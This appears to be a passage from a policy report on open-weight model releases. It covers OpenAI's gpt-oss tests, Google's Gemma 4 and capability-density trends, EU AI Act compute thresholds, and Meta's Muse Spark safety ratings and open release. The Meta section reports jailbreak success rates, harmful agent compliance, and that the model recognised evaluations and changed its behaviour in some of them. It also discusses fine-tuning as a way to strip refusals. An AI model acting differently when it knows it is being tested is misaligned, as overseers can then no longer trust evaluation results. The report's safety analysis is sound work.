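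Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should define the attacker they have in mind before testing. Zhang proposes describing the attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. OpenAI's description of its attacker covers skill and money reasonably well, but does not mention how long the attacker is prepared to wait. The test does not cover someone who downloads gpt-oss and returns to it in 2028 with the tools of that year.

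The usual reply is that such a person would have better models to choose from by then. Zhang notes that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an open model released in December 2025, only four months after gpt-oss, outscored GPT-5 on many reasoning tests. An attacker today has little reason to start from gpt-oss. This supports the claim that the release added little risk, because if better tools push gpt-oss to High, stronger open models with the same tools will reach it too. It doesn't show that gpt-oss will stay below High.

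The multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge also does little to distinguish strong models because, as Zhang points out, the best ones, open and closed alike, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. Wallace and colleagues put the retrained gpt-oss one point above o3 on this test, while the model card, which covers the final release version, puts o3 ahead. Margins of error are several points wide on some tests, so a one-point gap means very little. On the long written questions, the models had already passed the experts.

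In its defence, OpenAI says it did not base its conclusion on those two tests. ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench leave much more room for improvement, and every model, including o3, fell short of the expert baselines on both. The network simulations have the opposite problem because they were so hard that every model scored zero unaided. Those scores show that no model could do the whole job, but not how close any of them came.

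Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told a Canadian parliamentary hearing in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Applied strictly, this would rule out ever releasing a capable model openly based on tests alone. The fine-tuning study supports a more modest conclusion, that a skilled team probably could not have turned gpt-oss into a much more dangerous model with the methods available in mid-2025. That is far stronger evidence than a refusal rate, and much more than xAI published with Grok 2 in the same month.

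### No general successor by November 2026

OpenAI does not seem to have published a language model for everyday tasks, newer than gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. gpt-oss-safeguard, a version retrained to classify text, is too narrow to count. OpenAI listed several new models on its research index between July and early November 2026, including GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra, and described none of them as open. OpenAI's *Product News and Updates* adds GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, also without mentioning open weights.

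There is less evidence for the months before July. In the OpenAI forum thread *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, a user asked for a "GPT-OSS-2" distilled from GPT-5.5 and trained on web data from April 2026, which suggests that no successor existed yet. Fifteen months after its release, gpt-oss was therefore still OpenAI's only recent general open model. Other developers had begun comparing their models against it, as Alibaba did with its much smaller Qwen3.5 models.

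We can only guess why OpenAI has not followed up gpt-oss. It may simply see less commercial need. But Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small open models could reach High if progress continued at the same pace, and that safe releases would then need new methods, such as weights that resist harmful retraining. The 2025 test would probably be a good deal harder for a small model distilled from GPT-5.5 to pass than it was for gpt-oss.

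## Google's Gemma and the shrinking size of capable models

Google has released small open models alongside closed flagships for longer than OpenAI has. Since February 2024 it has released several generations of Gemma, a family of open models, while offering its strongest Gemini models only as a hosted service. The largest Gemma model had 27 billion parameters in mid-2024 and 31 billion in 2026, but the newer model scores far higher on tests. A developer that relies on small size as a safety measure therefore has to consider how long models of that size will remain weak.

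### What Google shares with Gemma

Google builds Gemma from the same technology as Gemini, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page, but that phrase does not specify how much the two families share. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) states that Gemma 4 uses Gemini's tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a model reads. Its training resembled that of Gemma 3, which Google distilled from a larger model it did not name. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure required by EU law, states that the company did not make Gemma 4 by modifying or fine-tuning an earlier model, so Gemma 4 is not simply a trimmed Gemini.

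Google launched Gemma 4 in four sizes on 2 April 2026 (9to5Google, *Google announces open Gemma 4 model with Apache 2.0 license*, 2026). A fifth size, with 12 billion parameters, followed on 3 June. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presented it as a model for laptops. In late November, Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models* documentation still featured Gemma 4 as the current generation.

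| Model | Parameters | Memory for compressed weights | MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam, no search | Terminal-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 19.2 GB | 85.2% | 19.5% | 36% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26 billion, 3.8 billion active | 16.2 GB | 82.6% | 8.7% | 14% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 7.65 GB | 77.2% | 5.2% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion, 4.5 billion "effective" | 2.3 GB | 69.4% | – | 8% |
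| Gemma 4 E2B | 5 billion, 2.3 billion "effective" | 0.8 GB | 60.0% | – | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 27 billion | – | 67.6% | – | 4% |

MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard expert questions. Terminal-Bench Hard is a set of tasks that a model has to complete by typing commands into a computer. The two smallest models keep many of their parameters in lookup tables, which Google leaves out of the "effective" parameter count. These two run on phones, and the largest model fits on a gaming graphics card.

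Gemma 4 is the first Gemma generation released under the Apache 2.0 licence. Google released earlier versions on its own, more restrictive terms, as The Decoder noted. Google has therefore moved in the opposite direction from xAI. It also has a commercial use for the smallest models. According to Google's *Gemma 4* announcement, Android developers can use them to build prototypes that will be compatible with Gemini Nano 4, Google's model for phones. The Gemma family also includes ShieldGemma, which classifies unsafe content, and Gemma Scope, a set of tools for studying what happens inside the models.

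### What Google has published about safety testing

Google says it put Gemma 4 through the same safety evaluations as Gemini and upheld the commitments in its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks. The findings it reports concern content policy on sexual abuse material, dangerous instructions, explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Google tested the models without external filters and found "minimal policy violations" at every size, but gave no rates. It reported no results from chemical, biological or cybersecurity tests, and no adversarial fine-tuning like OpenAI's on gpt-oss.

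Google had disclosed a little more about Gemma 3. In 2025 it tested those models with multiple-choice questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and concluded that they had little knowledge of these subjects.

Google published a separate report on the closed Gemini 3 Pro under the framework, covering those hazards along with cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. For each area, Google defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which the company updated two weeks after launching Gemma 4, keeps this approach.

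Google has published more about the dangerous abilities of Gemini 3 Pro, its closed model, than about those of Gemma 4, which it can't withdraw because the model is open. It may have reasoned that Gemma 4 is weaker, so a reassuring result for Gemini 3 Pro applies to it too. OpenAI made a similar argument by comparing gpt-oss with o3, but it tested both models, while Google's readers have to trust that the comparison holds.

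### Gemma against older flagships

About a year after launching Gemini 2.5 Pro, its flagship of March 2025, Google gave away a model that matches it on two tests. On the science test GPQA Diamond, Gemma 4 31B scored 84.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0%. On Humanity's Last Exam without search, the scores were 19.5% and 18.8%. The Gemma 4 report does not compare the models with any earlier Gemini, so the Gemini scores here come from Google's launch figures. The test conditions may have differed somewhat, and both tests consist of short written questions.

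People also seem to like Gemma's answers nearly as much as those of much larger models. On Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous replies, Gemma 4 31B was rated 1451 in June 2026, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, was rated 1450. The top closed model, Claude Fable 5, was rated 1508, which means voters would prefer its reply to Gemma's about 58% of the time. But Arena mostly reflects everyday requests, and a model can satisfy people on those even if it can't do the hardest work.

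The change within the Gemma family is just as large. Google says that E2B, the smallest Gemma 4 model, roughly matches Gemma 3 27B with a tenth of the parameters. The science and mathematics results support this, but E2B scored almost eight points lower on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge. Google's parameter comparison also leaves out E2B's lookup tables, and with them E2B has about a fifth as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B. Some of the gain comes from extra computation at run time, because E2B reasons at length before answering, which Gemma 3 could not do.

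### How capability density works

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this trend in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They work at Tsinghua University and ModelBest, a Chinese company that develops small models. Their measure, capability density, compares a model's actual size with the size a model trained with a standard recipe would need to get the same score.

The calculation starts with a reference curve. The team trained six small models, with between 5 million and 800 million parameters, on varying amounts of text. For each one they measured the loss on several benchmarks, a number that is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the correct answers. They fitted this equation to the results:

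L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (units of text) used in training. The team estimated the other values from the data. Loss falls as either the model or its training set grows.

A lower loss does not translate directly into a higher test score, and the smallest models scored little better than guessing. The team therefore used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve linking loss to score. With the training set fixed at a trillion tokens, the two steps give a function S = f(N), where S is the predicted score of a reference model of size N.

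To assess another model, the team ran this function backwards. If the model scores S, its effective parameter count is f⁻¹(S), the size of the reference model that would score the same. Its density is the effective count divided by the actual count:

ρ = f⁻¹(S) ÷ N

A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Xiao and colleagues found densities of about 3 for MiniCPM-3-4B and Gemma 2 9B, both released in 2024. Meta's first LLaMA models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1, which means a reference model could have matched them with less than a tenth of the parameters.

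Across 29 open models, the highest density available at any time doubled about every 3.3 months. The team later extended the analysis to 51 models released up to April 2025 and put the doubling time at about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. If density doubles, the size needed for a given level of performance halves:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(−t/3.5)

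N₀ is the size of the original model, t is the number of months since its release, and N(t) is the size that should be enough to match it by then. The formula describes the most efficient models of each period, and most developers will lag behind them. If the original model was inefficient for its time, a smaller model may match it sooner than the formula predicts.

### Checking the formula against gpt-oss

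OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters, in August 2025. By March 2026, seven months and two halvings later, the formula predicts that a model would need 117 ÷ 4, or about 29 billion, parameters to perform equally well. Alibaba released Qwen3.5-9B around then and reported a score of 82.5 on MMLU-Pro, against 80.8 for gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3.5-9B has about a thirteenth of gpt-oss-120b's parameters and less than a third of the number the formula predicts.

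Measured by total parameters, this comparison implies that the required size was halving every two months, but that measure overstates the newer model's advantage. Only 5.1 billion of gpt-oss-120b's parameters are active at each step, while Qwen3.5-9B is dense, so Qwen needs far less memory but more computation. Practitioners sometimes estimate the dense equivalent of a mixture-of-experts model by taking the square root of its total parameters times its active parameters. By this rough rule, gpt-oss-120b is equivalent to a dense model of about 24 billion parameters, and the required size halved about every five months.

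Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a better comparison because it is also a mixture-of-experts model and has a similar number of active parameters, 3.8 billion. It came out eight months after gpt-oss-120b and scored 82.6 on MMLU-Pro with 26 billion parameters, close to the 24 billion the law predicts for that date.

The agreement does not hold for competitive programming. OpenAI reported a Codeforces rating of 2622 for gpt-oss-120b, or 2463 without tools. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has a rating of 1718, and the larger 31-billion-parameter Gemma has 2150. By that measure, Google had not yet matched gpt-oss-120b at a quarter of its size. A halving time calculated from one benchmark therefore depends partly on which benchmark is chosen.

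Contamination is another problem. MMLU-Pro's questions have been public since 2024, so later models may have been trained on them, and developers can also tune a model to do well on a familiar type of question. Xiao and colleagues studied only base models, before instruction training, partly to limit this, but admit that they could not rule it out. *How far behind are open models* puts the gap between open and closed models at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which suggests how much contamination can matter.

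Other methods give a slower rate of progress. A doubling time of 3.5 months is an elevenfold improvement each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead tracks the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, and attributes about a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms after allowing for cheaper hardware. The two estimates need not agree, because one measures price and the other parameter count. But if the required size also fell by two-thirds each year, matching gpt-oss-120b after seven months would take about 62 billion parameters instead of 29 billion.

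### Why small models keep improving

Training data probably accounts for much of the improvement. Xiao and colleagues point out that Meta trained its first LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, which it cleaned more carefully. A small model costs little to run, so a developer that expects many users has good reason to spend more on training it.

Distillation also helps, but it does not guarantee an efficient model. Among the distilled or pruned models that Xiao and colleagues examined, only Gemma 2 9B had a higher density than its parent. The others, including the small Llama 3.2 models, did worse for their size than their parents. The team suspects that developers did not train these models for long enough after shrinking them.

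Reinforcement learning has raised scores mainly where software can check an answer, as in mathematics and programming. Models trained this way also learn to write long chains of reasoning before they reply, which lets a small model use more computation on a hard problem. Gemma 3 27B scored 20.8% on the 2026 AIME mathematics papers, and Gemma 4 12B, with less than half the parameters, scored 77.5%. Xiao and colleagues did not include run-time reasoning in their measure and suggested that a future version count computation instead of parameters.

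### From the frontier to a gaming card

In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated how long the best AI performance takes to reach a computer that an individual might own. It found that open models able to run on a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, matched the best performance of 6 to 12 months earlier. This appears to be the latest version of the estimate. Epoch warned that the true lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks.

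Gemma 4 31B falls at the slow end of that range, having matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on the two shared tests after about a year. Its compressed weights and the working memory for a long conversation take up about 20 of the card's 32 gigabytes. For open models of any size, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives an average lag of four months as of May 2026.

The lag therefore also limits how long authorities could control a given level of ability through data-centre operators, the route NTIA described.

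### What small models still lack

Small models know less than large ones. Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that better training can make reasoning more compact, but not isolated facts. No general principle reveals the year a particular museum opened, for example, so a model has to store it. Earlier research suggests that models hold between 2 and 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, which limits how much a small one can remember.

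Li tested this with 1,400 questions, ranging from common knowledge to the work of obscure computer scientists. Across 100 open models with known release dates, the share of questions that models of a given size could answer rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month, too little to distinguish from no change. If factual knowledge had followed the densing law, the gain would have been about 1.3 points a month. A mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count also predicted its knowledge better than its active parameter count did.

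Li probably exaggerated the link between size and knowledge by discarding questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. But Google's figures also suggest this link. In its 2025 comparison, Gemma 3 27B was about 12 points behind the closed Gemini 2.0 Pro on MMLU-Pro, but 34 points behind on SimpleQA, a test of recalling short facts (10% versus 44%).

Web access partly makes up for the gaps in a small model's knowledge. Gemma 4 26B-A4B's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8.7% to 17.2% with a search tool. These gaps therefore protect most against misuse when the missing information is not online, as with the unpublished laboratory procedures that OpenAI used to test gpt-oss.

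Small models also struggle with long agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions in sequence and has to recover from its own mistakes. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 scores eight points lower than the 31B on MMLU-Pro, but only half as high on Terminal-Bench Hard. The 12B beats the larger 26B-A4B on Terminal-Bench Hard, though it trails on the knowledge tests. This pattern would make sense if stored knowledge depended on total parameters and sustained work depended more on the number active at each step, but a comparison of only two models with different designs is weak evidence for that.

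An attacker breaking into a network needs this kind of persistence, so the limitation provides some safety, though it may not last. Gemma 3 27B scored 4% on the same test, and a model only slightly larger scored 36% a year later.

### Rules that count computation

The EU AI Act uses training computation as a proxy for danger. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Developers must evaluate such models, including by adversarial testing, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

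The Act exempts developers of open models from preparing the technical documentation it otherwise requires for regulators and for companies building on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, which is why Google published such a summary for Gemma 4. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a developer that trains an open model with more than 10^25 FLOP must prepare the documentation and meet the safety duties.

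A common approximation for training computation is six operations per parameter per token, or 6ND. By that rule, a 31-billion-parameter model would need about 54 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Google has not said how many tokens it used for Gemma 4 31B, but it trained Gemma 3 27B on 14 trillion. With the same amount of data, Gemma 4 31B would have taken about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a quarter of the threshold.

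Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024, with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold. The model scored about 73% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 85% for Gemma 4 31B and 77% for Gemma 4 12B. The presumption would therefore cover the weakest of the three on this test but probably not the other two. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was probably below the threshold too, since the 2.1 million processor-hours OpenAI reported work out to roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP at a typical training speed. OpenAI still thought the model capable enough to need worst-case testing.

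The Act's count of training computation largely omits two of the causes of small models' progress. One is the computation used to train a teacher model, which benefits its student. The Act's recitals include the generation of synthetic training data in the total, but do not mention training the model that generates it. The other is the computation users devote to reasoning at run time, which is not counted because it comes after training.

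The densing law concerns parameters rather than training computation, so it does not show by itself that the threshold is becoming obsolete at the same rate. If a developer makes a model four times smaller and trains it on four times as much text, the training computation stays the same. Computation is also a practical starting point for regulators, because a developer can estimate it before training begins and it is harder to manipulate than a benchmark score. The threshold was meant to pick out models for closer examination, and it still does that reasonably well for the largest new flagships.

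The threshold in the EU's AI Act is a poor guide for small open models, but the Act allows exceptions. The European Commission can change the threshold as algorithms improve, and it can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, including benchmark results and the number of users. A developer can also argue that a model above the threshold is not dangerous. But the Commission would need evidence of what a small model can do before designating it, and most such evidence appears only after release. By then, new duties for the developer come too late to affect the copies already downloaded.

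## Meta: from open Llama to closed Muse Spark and back to partial openness

Google has kept to one arrangement since 2024, but Meta has changed course twice. Meta published the weights of its strongest language models until 2025, kept their successor closed in April 2026, and then opened a later version of that successor in October. After testing the closed model in spring 2026, Meta rated its chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards, and some of the safeguards worked only on Meta's servers.

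| Model | First available | Parameters | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 billion | Open from launch |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | – | Hosted only |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Early August 2026 | 816 billion | Hosted |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | 30 billion | Open from launch |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | 816 billion, 42 billion active | Open version of Muse Spark 1.2 |
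| Muse Wonder | By mid-October 2026 | – | Hosted only |

### The end of the open Llama line

Meta started the Llama family in February 2023. According to Fortune (2026), the open models gave it influence across the AI industry, though rivals earned more by selling access to closed ones. Meta released its best models openly in those years, including Llama 3.1 405B, then its strongest, which it published on launch day in July 2024. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* quotes Zuckerberg as writing that year that "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue".

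Llama 4 went badly for Meta. *Life After Llama* reports that critics alleged benchmark answers had contaminated the model's training data. Meta previewed its largest model, Behemoth, that spring but never released it. In June 2025 the company spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer.

At the end of July 2025, Zuckerberg set out his plans for "superintelligence", AI that surpasses people. He still wanted to share its benefits widely but expected new safety problems, and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", Fortune (2025) reported. That wording left Meta free to open its next flagship or keep it closed.

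Meta kept Muse Spark closed when it launched on 8 April 2026. People could use it on Meta's website and in its app, and a few chosen customers could try it through an API. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it Meta's first AI model without open weights. It was the first among Meta's main language models, but the company had already withheld other models, such as the video generator Movie Gen.

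Muse Spark was also far better than any model Meta had released openly. It scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick. Only three models, all closed, scored higher. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said it had rebuilt its training methods over nine months and could now match Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. Meta had a model that its leading rivals might have wanted to copy for the first time in at least a year.

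Wang said in April that Meta had "plans to open-source future versions", so he did not present the closure as permanent.

### What Meta found in Muse Spark

Meta updated its policy on severe risks on the day it launched the model. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, as a more rigorous version of its earlier Frontier AI Framework. The new policy covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI systems. If Meta rates a model "high risk" in one of these areas, it may deploy the model only after adding safeguards and confirming that they reduce the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

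Meta published the results of applying this policy in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, twenty days after the launch. The company rated Muse Spark without safeguards a high chemical and biological risk because it could not rule out that public access would materially contribute to the kinds of disaster the framework describes. The rating was precautionary, like the one OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent, and does not prove that the model could guide a novice to a working weapon.

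Some of the tests behind the rating covered scientific skills with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. Muse Spark outscored GPT-5.4 on seven of the ten tests listed in Meta's summary. GPT-5.4 is a successor to GPT-5, which OpenAI had already treated as High in biology.

Other tests covered what Meta calls bottlenecks, the difficult steps that might stop someone from making or using a weapon. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on these tests, where higher scores mean greater ability.

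| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Model A matched Muse Spark on execution and beat it on biology. A developer that cared only about marginal risk could have argued in April that publishing Muse Spark would add little to the biological help people could already download. The argument would have been weaker for chemistry. Meta instead based its rating on what Muse Spark itself could contribute to a disaster. By that standard, Meta would presumably have rated model A high risk too, and anyone could already run that model without supervision.

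Meta rated Muse Spark's risks from cyberattacks and loss of control as moderate or lower. It based the cybersecurity rating partly on the model's weakness at hacking. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench test on the first attempt, compared with 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, and failed all ten scenarios in a harder test.

### Safeguards in the model and on the server

To reduce the chemical and biological risk, Meta made Muse Spark refuse requests on dangerous topics. It also built systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and others to monitor users' behaviour over long periods for signs of a serious threat. Meta said at launch that it had also filtered the model's training data.

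Detection and long-term monitoring stop once a person runs the model privately. Refusal training stays in the weights, but a user can train it away, as OpenAI showed with gpt-oss. Data filtered out of training stays missing until somebody adds it back through further training.

Meta therefore approved Muse Spark specifically for use in Meta AI, its own assistant. In June, Meta judged the same safeguards adequate for Muse Spark Contemplating, which reasons with several agents in parallel, and again released that version only within Meta AI, according to a report by Meta (2026). According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, the company let outside developers build on version 1.1 through a programming interface. Meta did not publish the model's weights, and its approvals did not establish whether Muse Spark would be safe to release for download.

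Muse Spark refused 98.0% of the prompts in a test of dangerous biology requests and 99.4% in one about chemical agents, more than any rival model tested. Meta ran both tests on the hosted service rather than the model alone, so the results do not show how often a downloaded copy would refuse.

For cybersecurity, Meta reported separate results for Muse Spark alone and for the complete Meta AI service. Attempts to trick the model into helping with an attack succeeded 9.0% of the time against the model alone and 8.2% against the service. Most of the resistance therefore came from the model itself and would have remained if Meta had released it openly. But the attackers in this test could only write prompts. When they adapted their approach over several turns to obtain other kinds of prohibited content, they succeeded 44.6% of the time, more often than against GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6.

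Hosting also limited what Muse Spark could do. In Meta's agent tests, it complied with 26.0% of harmful requests on the AgentHarm benchmark, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.4 and 8.2% for Opus 4.6. Meta treated most of its agent tests as a future baseline because Meta AI did not yet let users connect the tools that such attacks would need. When a model's weights are published, users can connect any tools they like as soon as it is released.

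Muse Spark may also have behaved differently in tests than it would in normal use. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found that Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta investigated and found that this affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch. Such doubts matter more for a downloadable model, because its developer can't step in if it behaves worse in use than in testing.

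### Muse Glimmer and Zuckerberg's case for openness

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. It also promised to open the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, about the size of the largest Gemma 4 model. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* page lists its licence as Apache 2.0 and its intended uses as coding agents, planning and work with images and documents.

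Meta made Glimmer by distilling Muse Spark, according to Glimmer's model card. A copy of that card accompanies *Optime 30B*, a repackaged version of Glimmer that somebody uploaded to Hugging Face under a new name. Meta's "high risk" rating for Muse Spark does not automatically apply to Glimmer, which is much smaller, but Glimmer's size alone does not rule out the same danger.

Zuckerberg published a long essay titled "The Future is for Everyone" with the August announcement, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. He rejected the view that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it, because he considers that concentration of power a serious danger. He also argued that wide access improves security because more people can find weaknesses and protect their systems, according to InfoCom's *Ο Zuckerberg προειδοποιεί κατά της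 συγκέντρωσης ισχύος στην εποχή της AI* (2026).

The security argument works best for software. A company that uses an open model to find a flaw in its software can often fix it within days, although an attacker using the same model may find it first. Biology offers fewer quick fixes, and Zuckerberg proposed that governments instead focus on controlling the production and distribution of dangerous materials and on getting treatments approved faster.

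If those controls were good enough, a model that explained how to make a weapon would matter less, because the person asking could not get the ingredients. But Zuckerberg was recommending better controls, so he evidently thought the existing ones inadequate. Meta would be releasing models before governments had built the defences he was counting on. His proposal also does not replace a limit on what a model may contribute to an attack, the test Meta had applied to Muse Spark under its framework in April.

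### A ten-week delay

Meta kept its promise on 15 October, about nine weeks after making it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model for coding and long tasks that accepts up to a million tokens at once. The "US" in the title matters because the leading open models were Chinese.

PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by Meta's PyTorch team, identifies the model as the August version with additional safety training. LLM Gateway's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor*, a reseller's page, dates one tier of the hosted model to 6 August. The weights therefore came out 70 days after the hosted version, though six months had passed since the original Muse Spark launched.

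Muse Spark 1.2 is the clearest case so far of a company delaying the release of a model's weights. Meta announced that it would release them within days of offering the model as a service, and then did. xAI waited about a year to release the weights of Grok 2, and Mistral waited 23 days to release those of Large 4.

Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model when Meta released it openly. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta had recently launched Muse Wonder, a stronger model that it intends to keep proprietary. Meta also had Muse Spark 1.3. TechCentral.ie counts Muse Spark Open as only the second open model in the series, after Glimmer, so the original Muse Spark and versions 1.1 and 1.3 stayed closed.

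The open and closed models are more alike than their version numbers suggest, though. According to PyTorch, Muse Spark Open has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3. Meta therefore released the base of a newer product but withheld the later training that distinguishes the two.

Muse Spark Open is also surprisingly easy to run for its size. Meta says it fits on two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Its 816 billion parameters would take about 1,630 gigabytes at 16 bits each but 816 gigabytes at 8 bits, so the version that fits must be compressed. The two machines are expensive, but a small company or a wealthy individual could buy them. This recent near-flagship can therefore run in an office, whereas NTIA expected large models to need data centres.

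### The $20 million limit

Meta released Muse Spark Open under its own Muse Model License, which it says lets "many developers" use the model for free. The main restriction is that a business with gross revenue above $20 million over the previous twelve months must notify Meta and sign a separate agreement before offering the model, or outputs derived from it, through an API or hosted service, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*.

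The limit includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a start-up with $3 million in sales that belongs to a $50 million group would need Meta's agreement to host the model, while an independent start-up of the same size would not. As Financial Express describes it, the rule does not seem to affect a large company that only uses the model internally.

Meta's terms for Llama had been looser, requiring a separate agreement only from companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users, a handful of technology giants. The new limit covers most established cloud providers. It is still less restrictive than Mistral's licence for Large 4, which makes no exception for small hosts. Unlike xAI with Grok 2, Meta also lets people use its model to train other models, including through distillation. The revenue limit probably disqualifies Meta from the EU's open-source exemption.

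The limit does little to improve safety. A host with $1 million in revenue can offer the model to the public without filters, and a person who downloads it for private use doesn't have to pay or report to anyone. Meta could require precautions in its agreements with larger hosts, but those companies are the most likely to have a security team already.

### What changed between April and October

Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* reports that Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people can modify open weights and deploy them on their own. PyTorch describes the aim as making the model harder to misuse when no surrounding system protects it. Meta also says it assessed the model under its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" and that the model met the thresholds for release.

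The additional training should help when people download the model and use it unchanged, because stronger refusals partly make up for the loss of Meta's filters and monitoring. A company that hosts the model can add filters such as Meta's Llama Guard, but someone with bad intentions will leave them out.

Extra refusals are much less useful against someone who retrains the model. Meta's engineers made their training software, TorchTitan, work with Muse Spark Open from the first day, for both reinforcement learning and ordinary fine-tuning. Legitimate developers want these tools, and many would choose another model if Muse Spark Open lacked them. But Meta had to expect that somebody would use them to remove the refusals.

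The model's size offers some protection, because retraining all 816 billion parameters takes far more hardware than running them on two desktop computers. But other methods need less hardware because they leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. An attacker also needs to succeed only once, because other people can then download the result.

Neither Meta's announcement nor the PyTorch post mentions adversarial fine-tuning or any other test of how well the safety training survives modification. Meta describes the safeguards as strong, but its announcement gives no refusal rates. It also omits the model's chemical and biological risk rating before safeguards, and does not say whether the thresholds changed when Meta renamed the framework. Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results, and published the weights before its full evaluation report,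 which it promises "soon".

The most important omission from the October announcement is the model's risk rating before safeguards. In April Meta considered Muse Spark too risky to deploy without safeguards, and several of those safeguards cannot be included in a download. To apply the same standard in October, Meta would have needed evidence that version 1.2 was less capable in chemistry and biology, or that its refusals could withstand retraining. Otherwise it must have changed the standard, perhaps by considering what other open models could already do. Meta did not indicate which of these possible explanations is right, and they have very different implications for the next release.

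Lower capability seems the least likely explanation. Meta reported that version 1.1 improved on the original on many benchmarks, and nothing suggests that 1.2 was less capable. Meta could have deliberately removed hazardous knowledge, but that would have been worth announcing.

Meta's reassuring cybersecurity rating from April is also out of date. It depended partly on Muse Spark being poor at carrying out attacks. Muse Spark Open is a coding model that Meta trained to work through long tasks, correct its own mistakes, control a computer and coordinate other agents. A model needs the same skills to break into a network, so the open version needs a new cybersecurity assessment that tests it with its refusals removed.

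### Safety and commercial motives

Zuckerberg and Wang have both given safety as a reason for keeping some models closed. In October, Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie. The April report partly supports him, since Meta had just rated its model as high risk and so had good reason not to publish the weights.

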